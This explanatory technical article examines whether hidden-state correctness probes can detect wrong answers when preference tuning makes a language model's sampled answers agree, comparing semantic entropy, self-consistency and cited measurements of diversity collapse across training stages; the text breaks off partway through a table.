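# Do hidden-state probes still detect wrong answers when preference tuning makes a model's samples agree?

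## Background: two ways to detect a wrong answer, and what preference tuning does to one of them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can state a false answer as fluently as a true one. Error detection is the task of estimating whether an answer is wrong without having the correct answer. One common approach draws several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Another trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the network computes internally while it writes. The first approach works only if the model's answers vary when they are unreliable, and the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant can remove that variation. In *Confidently Wrong*, a study of financial question answering, Wang (2026) argues that the remaining errors are especially harmful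 because they are stated without the hedging that would prompt a second look, so they pass both automated filters and the reader's own judgment.

### One question, ten answers

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of France to illustrate the idea behind sampling. A model that has learned the fact answers Paris every time, while one that hasn't may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin.

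In an invented case where this goes wrong, someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The base checkpoint, which is the model after only its first stage of training, answers Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once. That split gives the user a reason to check. The aligned checkpoint, which is the same model after further training as an assistant, answers Sydney all ten times. The answer is still wrong, but agreement between samples no longer distinguishes it from a correct answer, such as the Paris that the model gives ten times for France.

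Real models show the same narrowing. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers per question from the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The base version's answers fell into 9.26 groups per question on average, and the aligned version's into 3.58. Liu grouped answers by overlapping spelling, so some groups may differ only in wording. Agreement is often harmless. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model correctly answered all ten times that the seeds pass through the body without harm. Answers about what Paul Revere said during his midnight ride were split between the popular misquotation and the historical wording.

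A question is collapsed if all its sampled answers have the same meaning. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in all or nearly all samples. The watermelon question and the invented Sydney question are both collapsed, and a useful detector would have to tell them apart.

### The training stages

In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base checkpoint. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers use the later training stages to close that gap.

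Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Preference tuning then trains the model on which of two answers people, or a reward model standing in for them, prefer. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

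P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The training objective is the score minus β times a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model that training started from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the penalized problem, in which each answer y to a prompt x has probability

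π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula makes Z(x) cancel. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where y⁺ is the answer that the labeler preferred and y⁻ the other one. Each training step raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

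The solution also shows why samples can converge. Suppose the 6/3/1 split over Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne survives supervised fine-tuning, and labelers who share the misconception prefer Sydney to either rival in 62% of comparisons. That corresponds to a reward lead of 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula multiplies the odds of Sydney against each rival by e⁵, or about 148. This raises Sydney's probability from 0.6 to 0.996, and the chance that ten samples all say Sydney from 0.6% to about 96%. Actual training runs only approach this optimum, and Liu found collapse on just 4% of questions in Zephyr, an open chat model tuned by DPO with the same β. The calculation therefore explains how collapse can happen but doesn't predict how often it will.

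Some of this narrowing is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but do not want it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. They add that the drift penalty is partly meant to preserve variety and keep the model from settling on single high-reward answers. Concentrating on the preferred answer improves the model when people prefer the correct one, but produces a confident error when they prefer a plausible wrong one.

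Current recipes add further stages and vary the order. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after this later training, describes one open model, OLMo 2 7B, whose developers followed DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (tasks where a program can check the result). The developers of another, Apertus 1.5 8B, ran reinforcement learning before DPO. Whether researchers can attribute collapse to a particular stage depends on which checkpoints the developers release. *Olmo 3* (2025) accompanied the release of checkpoints from every stage of a model family's training, but the largest dense Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, has no public base checkpoint.

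### Semantic entropy

Sampling-based detectors compute a score from how much several answers to one question disagree. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extended in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It addresses a problem with ordinary entropy over sentences, which counts "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as two different outcomes, although a model that wavers between them is not uncertain about which city is the capital. Calculating semantic entropy takes three steps.

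Sampling means drawing several answers from the model with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unscaled. They then drew one more at temperature 0.1 and scored that answer for correctness.

Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The word "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. When they checked 300 of its groupings by hand, it was right in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another. It can wrongly merge answers or wrongly separate them. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the launch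 dates "1998" and "1 October 1998" landed in separate groups, which raised the entropy although the answers did not conflict.

**Compute the entropy.** Give each group C a probability p(C), and then

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

A group's probability can be the sum of the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. The discrete version instead uses the group's share of the samples, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

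With natural logarithms, the three groups in the base checkpoint's 6/3/1 split contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, so SE ≈ 0.90. SE reaches its maximum, log 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten answers have different meanings, and is 0 when they all have the same meaning, because the single group then has p(C) = 1 and log 1 = 0.

No term in the formula depends on whether an answer is true, so ten samples of "Sydney" score 0, and so do ten of "Paris". *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an example of two questions, each sampled five times. If the model has learned plenty about one topic and little about the other, but gives the same answer every time to each question, semantic entropy rates the two answers as equally reliable. The paper adds that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong.

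Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed gives a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Preference tuning can change how many errors are of each kind.

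Drawing more samples helps only if the model occasionally gives a different answer. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studies systems that retrieve documents before answering, and reports that in one configuration 68% of wrong answers still showed no disagreement after 20 samples. Any score that uses only the spread of the answers misses such errors, however it weights the answers.

### Self-consistency, token entropy and P(True)

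Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer given. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the term for a way of improving answers: sample many lines of reasoning and keep the most frequent result. As a confidence score, Wang writes it as

c(x) = (1/k) Σ match(aᵢ, a₀),

where a₀ is the answer that the user receives, a₁ to aₖ are k fresh samples, and match is 1 if two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For the base checkpoint's split, with Sydney as the answer given, c = 0.6. On a collapsed question c = 1, again regardless of truth.

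The other cheap scores are output-level signals, which come from the model's output probabilities and do not depend on comparing samples. Token entropy applies the entropy formula to the choice of each next token v at position t:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens).

Averaging Hₜ over the answer gives one number, the answer's token entropy. If the model puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, Hₜ is 0.33; at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Token entropy can differ between two collapsed questions because ten matching samples do not determine the underlying probability. An answer with probability 0.9 still comes up ten times out of ten in about 35% of trials. However, token entropy also rises when the model has several ways to phrase the same fact, which is the weakness semantic entropy was meant to fix.

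P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. It originates in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. In the version that Wang uses, a new prompt repeats the question and the answer and asks for a verdict, and the score is

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")),

with spelling variants of each word counted together. It costs one additional pass through the network. Farquhar and colleagues used a richer prompt that also lists the other sampled answers and includes solved examples. On a collapsed question that list contains one answer ten times over.

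### Hidden states and the correctness probe

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network turns input tokens into output probabilities. The network first converts each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates that vector by adding the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state h at that layer and position. A final step converts the last layer's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

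A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the answer is correct. The usual choice is logistic regression:

m = σ(w·h + b).

The weights w hold one number for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. To fit them, researchers collect answers from the model, label each one right or wrong against a reference, store the hidden states, and choose the w and b that best predict the labels. The language model itself does not change. Researchers differ on which hidden state to use: Wang averages over all tokens of the generated answer at two-thirds of the network's depth, while Kossen and colleagues take a single position, either just before the answer begins or at its end. (The latter also train a variant, the semantic entropy probe, to predict high semantic entropy in place of correctness.)

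The probe needs only one pass because the model already computes the hidden states while writing its answer. In models of this kind, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so it doesn't change once the model has processed that token. Wang puts the added computation at one inner product per answer, compared with eight further generations for self-consistency. However, the probe needs labeled answers for training and access to the network's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface.

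The probe's score can differ between questions even when the samples for each question are identical. Semantic entropy depends only on how the samples divide into groups, so it is the same for every collapsed question, where all ten samples fall in one group. The probe's score is computed from the hidden state, which depends on the question and the answer. A simplified example has two numbers per hidden state and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. For the France question, h = (1.0, 0.5) gives w·h = 1.5 and m = 0.82. For the Australia question, h = (0.2, 0.9) gives w·h = −0.5 and m = 0.38. Both questions are collapsed, but the probe gives the Australia answer a much lower probability of being correct.

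Liang and colleagues point out that hidden states determine token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution over meanings, and that each step loses information. Many different hidden states therefore lead to the same distribution over meanings. If two questions look identical at the level of meanings but the model answers only one correctly, no method confined to that level can separate them, though a method that reads hidden states might.

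This argument shows only that a usable trace of the error might remain in the hidden states, and measurement is needed to settle whether it does. Hidden states differ between any two questions, if only because the topics differ, and the difference need not be related to correctness. Liang and colleagues themselves distinguish the information present in a vector from the information a given classifier can use. Preference tuning also updates the network's weights, so it can alter the hidden states along with the answers.

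### AUROC, and the question to test

The standard measure for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The risk is 1 − m for a correctness probe and the entropy itself for semantic entropy.

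Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct answers risks of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer at 0.8 ranks above all three correct ones, for 3 points. The wrong answer at 0.4 ranks below 0.6, ties with 0.4 and ranks above 0.1, for 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If the same five answers all come from collapsed questions, semantic entropy gives each a risk of 0, so all six pairs are ties and the AUROC is 3/6 = 0.5. Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 50.0% on collapsed questions for both models and both datasets they tested.

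An average over all questions can hide how each method performs when samples agree. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the final hidden state. They inferred that arbitrary errors, which show up as disagreement between samples, were a main category of mistakes in the models they tested, which included Llama 2 Chat and early Falcon and Mistral assistants. But these averages combine questions on which samples disagree with collapsed questions, on which they agree. Semantic entropy can do no better than chance within the collapsed group. The comparison doesn't show whether a correctness probe does better there, by ranking wrong answers as riskier than correct ones more often than chance would.

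## Measuring how far a model's answers have collapsed

Semantic entropy can do no better than chance on collapsed questions, so the damage to a sampling-based detector depends on how common those questions are. The single-cluster rate measures this as the share of test questions on which all the sampled answers fall into one group. A developer could ignore a rate of 2%, but at 40% the detector cannot rank the answers to two fifths of the questions against one another.

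### Computing the rate

For each question, the tester draws N answers independently, groups them by meaning and records whether there is only one group. Then

single-cluster rate = (questions with one group) / (all questions).

The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer can run it on any questions, including those from real users. For the same reason, the rate doesn't distinguish harmless agreement from confident errors.

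The measured collapse depends on the number of samples, the temperature, the maximum answer length and the method used to group answers. In the main experiments of *The Alignment Tax*, Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1, cut them off at 40 tokens and grouped them by how much their spelling overlapped.

The more samples are drawn, the less likely they are to all agree. If the model gives the possible meanings of an answer probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that N samples all agree is p₁ᴺ + p₂ᴺ + …. For example, three samples will all give an answer with probability 0.9 about 73% of the time, and ten samples will do so about 35% of the time. On the 790 TruthfulQA questions that Liu used, the samples all agreed for 46.3% of questions with three samples, 41.9% with five and 40.0% with either seven or ten. This slow decline suggests that when samples all agree, it is usually because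 one answer is heavily dominant, and rarely by chance.

Temperature rescales the model's token probabilities before sampling. Values below 1 favor the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. With five samples per question on 50 questions, Liu found that 62% of questions collapsed at temperature 0.3, 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Liu also tried nucleus sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen total probability. On 200 questions, the collapse rate was 28.5% with the standard settings, 30.0% when the kept tokens held 95% of the probability, and 33.5% when they held 90%. Liu concludes that no decoding strategy undoes the collapse. The better evidence for this is the run at temperature 1.5, where only two fewer of the 50 questions collapsed than at 1.0. Nucleus sampling and low temperatures both remove variety, so neither could have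 restored it.

Grouping matters most. Liu's main method turns each answer into its set of two-character sequences and computes the Jaccard similarity of two such sets,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the share of all their sequences that both contain. Two answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 go in the same group, and two answers can also end up together through a third that resembles both. The method is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it can fail in either direction. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" share 26 of 39 sequences, a similarity of 0.67, so the method treats them as one answer. The bare reply "Sydney" has a similarity of only 0.16 to the full sentence naming the same city, so the method treats those as two.

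Liu's alternative uses embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes to represent a text's content. It groups answers whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The entailment test used in semantic entropy is stricter because it requires each answer to imply the other.

### Why a slight preference can make ten samples agree

The background section stated the formula for the optimum of preference tuning without proof. The derivation starts from the quantity that training maximizes. For a fixed prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution π over answers that maximizes

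Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref that training started from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

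r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The same form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first has a reward 0.2 higher than the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers would prefer the first answer to either of the others in only 55% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the first answer's weight by e², or 7.39. The three weights become 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives the first answer a probability of 0.88. The chance that ten samples all give this answer rises from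 about 0.1% to 28%.

The outcome is very sensitive to β. With the same rewards, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the first answer's probability from 0.73 to 0.98 and the chance of ten identical samples from 4% to 83%. The reward can also change which answer dominates. If labelers slightly prefer the second answer instead, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76 at β = 0.1. Whether an answer is correct affects the formula only through the reward, so the arithmetic is the same whether the preferred answer is right or wrong.

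By the same formula, tuning should preserve variety among answers with equal rewards, because they keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. On this account, maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and must be set carefully to do so. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward.

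A real network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it can then collapse further than the formula implies. If valid answers earn 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the exact optimum for very small β is the reference model restricted to valid answers, which may still be varied. If the network cannot reach that distribution, the same objective pushes it toward policies that produce only a few of the valid answers. The prediction is qualitative, so the paper gives no expected single-cluster rate for any model.

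### Base and aligned checkpoints compared

Liu's central comparison uses the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA and the main settings described above. All models ran with weights compressed to four bits. The last column gives the average number of groups that the ten answers form.

| Checkpoint | Single-cluster rate | Mean groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
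| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr (the same model after DPO) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3, final | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |

For Qwen3-14B, the samples all fell into a single cluster on 2 of 200 questions in the base version and 57 in the aligned version, a difference far too large to be chance. Compression can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both versions. The other aligned models collapse much less, and Mistral-7B-Instruct has the same rate as the Qwen base checkpoint. Preference tuning alone is therefore a poor predictor of a model's single-cluster rate, and Liu rightly advises measuring each model separately.

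The comparison is weaker evidence about meaning because Liu grouped the base models' answers only by spelling. Some of the 27.5-point gap may therefore come from the aligned model's more uniform style.

### What the grouping method changes

*The Alignment Tax* reports a higher headline figure than the one in the table. Over all 790 questions, 40% collapse by spelling overlap and 79% by embeddings. If the settings were otherwise the same, about 44% of the 590 questions outside the first 200 must have collapsed by spelling overlap, so those 200 are not representative of the whole benchmark. Liu treats spelling overlap as the conservative choice because it gives the lower rate. On 322 questions, the answers formed several groups by spelling but only one by embeddings, which Liu interprets as the same content in different words.

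On the 200-question subset, spelling overlap gives a rate of 28.5%, while three sizes of the DeBERTa entailment model give 9.0%, 6.0% and 6.5%. Spelling overlap is therefore not the most conservative method Liu tried.

Liu's explanation is that entailment models split answers that agree on the main point but add different details. One answer may say that watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly, and another may say the same and mention fiber. The two do not strictly imply each other, although a user would call them the same answer. This explanation is reasonable, and a small check gives it limited support. On 30 questions whose answers formed a single group by embeddings, an average of 19.0% of answer pairs entailed each other, compared with 9.2% on 20 questions whose answers formed several groups. The difference is in the expected direction, but about four fifths of the pairs that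 embeddings placed in a single group still failed the entailment test.

Embeddings can make the opposite error and group different answers together. Two contradictory answers to one question share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may lie close together. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Liu found a collapse rate of 1.0% by spelling overlap on 200 questions, but on 50 questions one embedding model gave 78% and an independent one gave 92%. Liu takes the second embedding model's higher rate as confirmation. However, the two models' group counts for each question had a correlation of only 0.033. Both models classed most questions as collapsed, but their results hardly matched on which questions had more varied answers. This matters because a test of probes on collapsed questions has to identify the individual questions.

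The similarity threshold adds more uncertainty, and Liu's figures for it contradict each other. In the main text, the rate measured by spelling overlap rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. In the appendix, it falls from 59% to 28.7% as the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.6. The rate cannot rise with the threshold, because a stricter threshold can only split groups. For embeddings, the appendix gives rates on 200 questions of 95.5% at a threshold of 0.70, 71.5% at 0.85 and 18.0% at 0.95.

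Liu suggests distrusting sampling-based detectors when the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. Mistral-7B-Instruct exceeds that threshold if the tester groups answers by embeddings, but not if the tester groups them by spelling. A rate therefore means little without its grouping method, and comparing two checkpoints requires the same method for both. The choice of method matters less for short answers because they leave less room for extra detail. When Kuhn and colleagues checked entailment groupings by hand, more than 90% were right.

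### What the answer length changes

A 40-token limit cuts many answers off after a sentence or so, by which point they may have only restated the question. Liu tested the effect of the limit on 50 questions, using the aligned Qwen3-14B and grouping answers by spelling overlap. As the limit rose from 40 tokens to 100 and then 200, the collapse rate fell from 32% to 10% and then 8%, and the mean number of groups rose from 3.02 to 7.46 and then 8.30.

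Liu points out that part of this fall is mechanical, since longer texts have more room to differ in spelling. Liu argues that the small change between 100 and 200 tokens isolates a genuine component, in which alignment suppresses diversity of meaning. However, a rate of 8% is only four questions out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%. Liu also states that five questions stayed collapsed at all three lengths, which is impossible if only four were collapsed at the longest.

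Liu elsewhere reports a rate of 33.5% on 200 questions at the same 200-token limit and presents it as a larger repeat of the 50-question test. The two tests used different models and grouping methods, so their results neither conflict nor confirm each other. The 8% comes from Qwen3-14B with answers grouped by spelling. The 33.5% comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct with answers grouped by embeddings at a threshold of 0.85, and it would be 61.5% at 0.80 or 14.0% at 0.90.

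The abstract of *The Alignment Tax* contrasts the 33.5% with 0% for the base model. Liu measured the base models only by spelling overlap, so the two figures differ in grouping method as well as checkpoint. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions drawn from Google searches, 58.0% of 200 questions collapsed for Mistral-7B-Instruct when answers were grouped by embeddings. The test included no base checkpoint, so it can't show how much of that agreement comes from later training. One of the collapsed questions asks what language people speak in Cuba, which any competent model should answer consistently.

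### Does DPO cause the collapse?

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO and says that supervised fine-tuning largely preserves diversity. The main evidence is the sequence from Mistral-7B to Zephyr, in which the rate rises from 0% to 1.5% (three of 200 questions) after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% (eight of 200) after DPO. The change that Liu assigns to DPO is therefore a net increase of five questions. Even in the case most favorable to Liu's claim, where the three questions that had already collapsed stayed collapsed and five more collapsed, an exact test on the paired results would give p = 0.06.

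The much smaller p-values that Liu reports come from the number of groups per question, which fell by about the same amount in both stages, 0.64 on average with supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 with DPO. Token entropy is better evidence that DPO caused more of the collapse. Averaged over 200 questions, it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 with supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 with DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the total drop.

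A training stage can also appear to cause most of the collapse just because it came last. For example, if an answer starts with a probability of 0.5 and its odds triple in supervised fine-tuning and again in DPO, its probability rises to 0.75 and then 0.9. The chance that ten samples all give that answer rises from 0.1% to 6% and then 35%. Most of the visible collapse therefore occurs during DPO, although both stages changed the odds by the same factor.

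Liu's second sequence, from Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu-3, does not support the claim that DPO drives collapse. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the mean number of groups from 9.46 to 9.02, and the remaining training raised it to 9.31. Liu cites p = 0.008 for this last step as evidence for the claim, but the significant change was an increase in variety. The step also combined DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, so the effect of DPO alone is unknown. The aligned Qwen3-14B is by far the most collapsed model, but its collapse cannot be attributed to a particular stage because no checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning is public.

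### What other studies find about the training stages

The public checkpoints of the Olmo 3 family allow a more detailed comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, which is 0 when the answers are identical. They followed three lines of training from one base model. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

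| Line and task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think, TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, TruthfulQA | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | none | none | single stage | 93% |
| RL-Zero, TruthfulQA | none | none | single stage | 99% |

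On TruthfulQA, the benchmark Liu used, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of answer diversity in the Think line, while DPO caused most of it in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data. The fine-tuning examples for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. DPO had little diversity left to remove in Think because the answers had already converged.

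The Instruct line, however, started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, so it is not a clean example of supervised fine-tuning from a base model. On TruthfulQA, the distance between answers fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 in the Think checkpoint, rose to 0.327 after the second round of fine-tuning, and then fell to 0.158 with DPO. The −8 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a large recovery. The recovery shows that further training on different data can restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse, and that fine-tuning on the output of only two models caused the steep early loss in Think. But the preference data also differed between the lines, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data.

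Their results also address whether Liu measured meaning or style. Lexical diversity (how varied the wording is) stayed level or rose after the later training, while the distance between embeddings fell. The aligned models used varied wording for increasingly similar content. On TruthfulQA, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from 3.8 in the base model to 1.7 in the final Instruct model and 1.5 in the final Think model. Switching off the written reasoning did not restore the variety.

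RL-Zero training used no KL penalty, yet the models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, which a simple reading of the KL formula would not predict. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, and rewards for mathematics or code may do little to favor one answer to a TruthfulQA question over another. The diversity came with lower accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, of which RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

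Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. On the same mathematics problems, taking the majority answer of 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right most of the time, and its samples added almost no independent information. On TruthfulQA, majority voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% and the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6%. Karouzos and colleagues explain Think's drop as convergence on the misconceptions that the questions were written to provoke. Since the base model's accuracy also fell, some of that convergence was present before any later training.

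### Branching factor

Single-cluster rates count whole answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure concentration one token at a time, using the branching factor:

BF = exp(H(Y | x) / L).

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over complete outputs to the prompt x, and L is the output length in tokens. The branching factor is the effective number of choices per token. A model that always picks evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4, and one that always writes the same text has a factor of 1. Across tasks and Llama models, the aligned versions had branching factors two to five times lower than the base versions. At the start of an answer, the gap was sometimes tenfold (12 versus 1.2).

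The training stage with the largest effect again varied by model. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it by 25.6% and supervised fine-tuning by 14.9%. In a separate set of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO then lowered it to 2.17, and so did PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest outputs avoided part of the reduction.

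A question can have a low branching factor without being collapsed. Suppose a 20-token answer is fixed except for one token, where the model chooses evenly between Sydney and Canberra. The total entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the branching factor is exp(0.69/20) ≈ 1.04, but ten samples would nearly always include both cities. Conversely, a collapsed question can have a high branching factor if the model phrases the same claim in many ways.

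Yang and colleagues also found that a base model can produce narrow outputs with very little prompting. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of an answer, while a smaller aligned model supplied single words where the base model was unsure. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped soon afterwards. They conclude that alignment mainly steers the model onto predictable paths it had already learned. An assistant-style opening given to only one of two checkpoints could therefore change the measured gap between them.

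Output length can also distort these comparisons, because aligned models tend to write longer answers. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore measured both the branching factor and the total entropy of a model's outputs, which includes the uncertainty about where they end. They compared base and instruct versions of three models, with 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. On story writing, the branching factor of Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.68 to 2.16, but its total entropy rose by 29% because the stories were longer. On mathematics, the branching factor of Qwen3-8B was 1.23 in the base version and 1.16 in the instruct version, so nearly all of the concentration predated instruction tuning.

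Model size may also affect how far answers collapse. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories. They used a language model to label each story's location, genre and six other features, then measured variety by the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruct models generally wrote less varied ones. When the researchers trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone, variety fell as the number of examples grew, so this kind of narrowing can happen without preference tuning. Stories have no single correct answer, so the trend with size may not carry over to factual questions. In Liu's results, the largest aligned model, Qwen3-14B, collapsed the most, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama collapsed more often than the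 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

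## Separating the questions on which all samples agree

A high single-cluster rate is a problem for a sampling-based detector only when the model's samples also agree on wrong answers. If they agreed only on correct answers, agreement would be a reliable sign of correctness. An AUROC calculated over a whole test set can obscure how many wrong answers the samples agree on.

### How collapsed questions enter the overall score

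Let c be the share of correct answers that are collapsed, w the share of wrong answers that are collapsed, and A the detector's AUROC among the answers that are not. AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random correct one. Semantic entropy gives every collapsed answer a risk of 0 and every other answer a higher risk, so there are four possible pairings:

| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Share of pairs | Average score |
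|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Collapsed | cw | 0.5 (a tie) |
| Not collapsed | Collapsed | c(1 − w) | 1 |
| Collapsed | Not collapsed | (1 − c)w | 0 |
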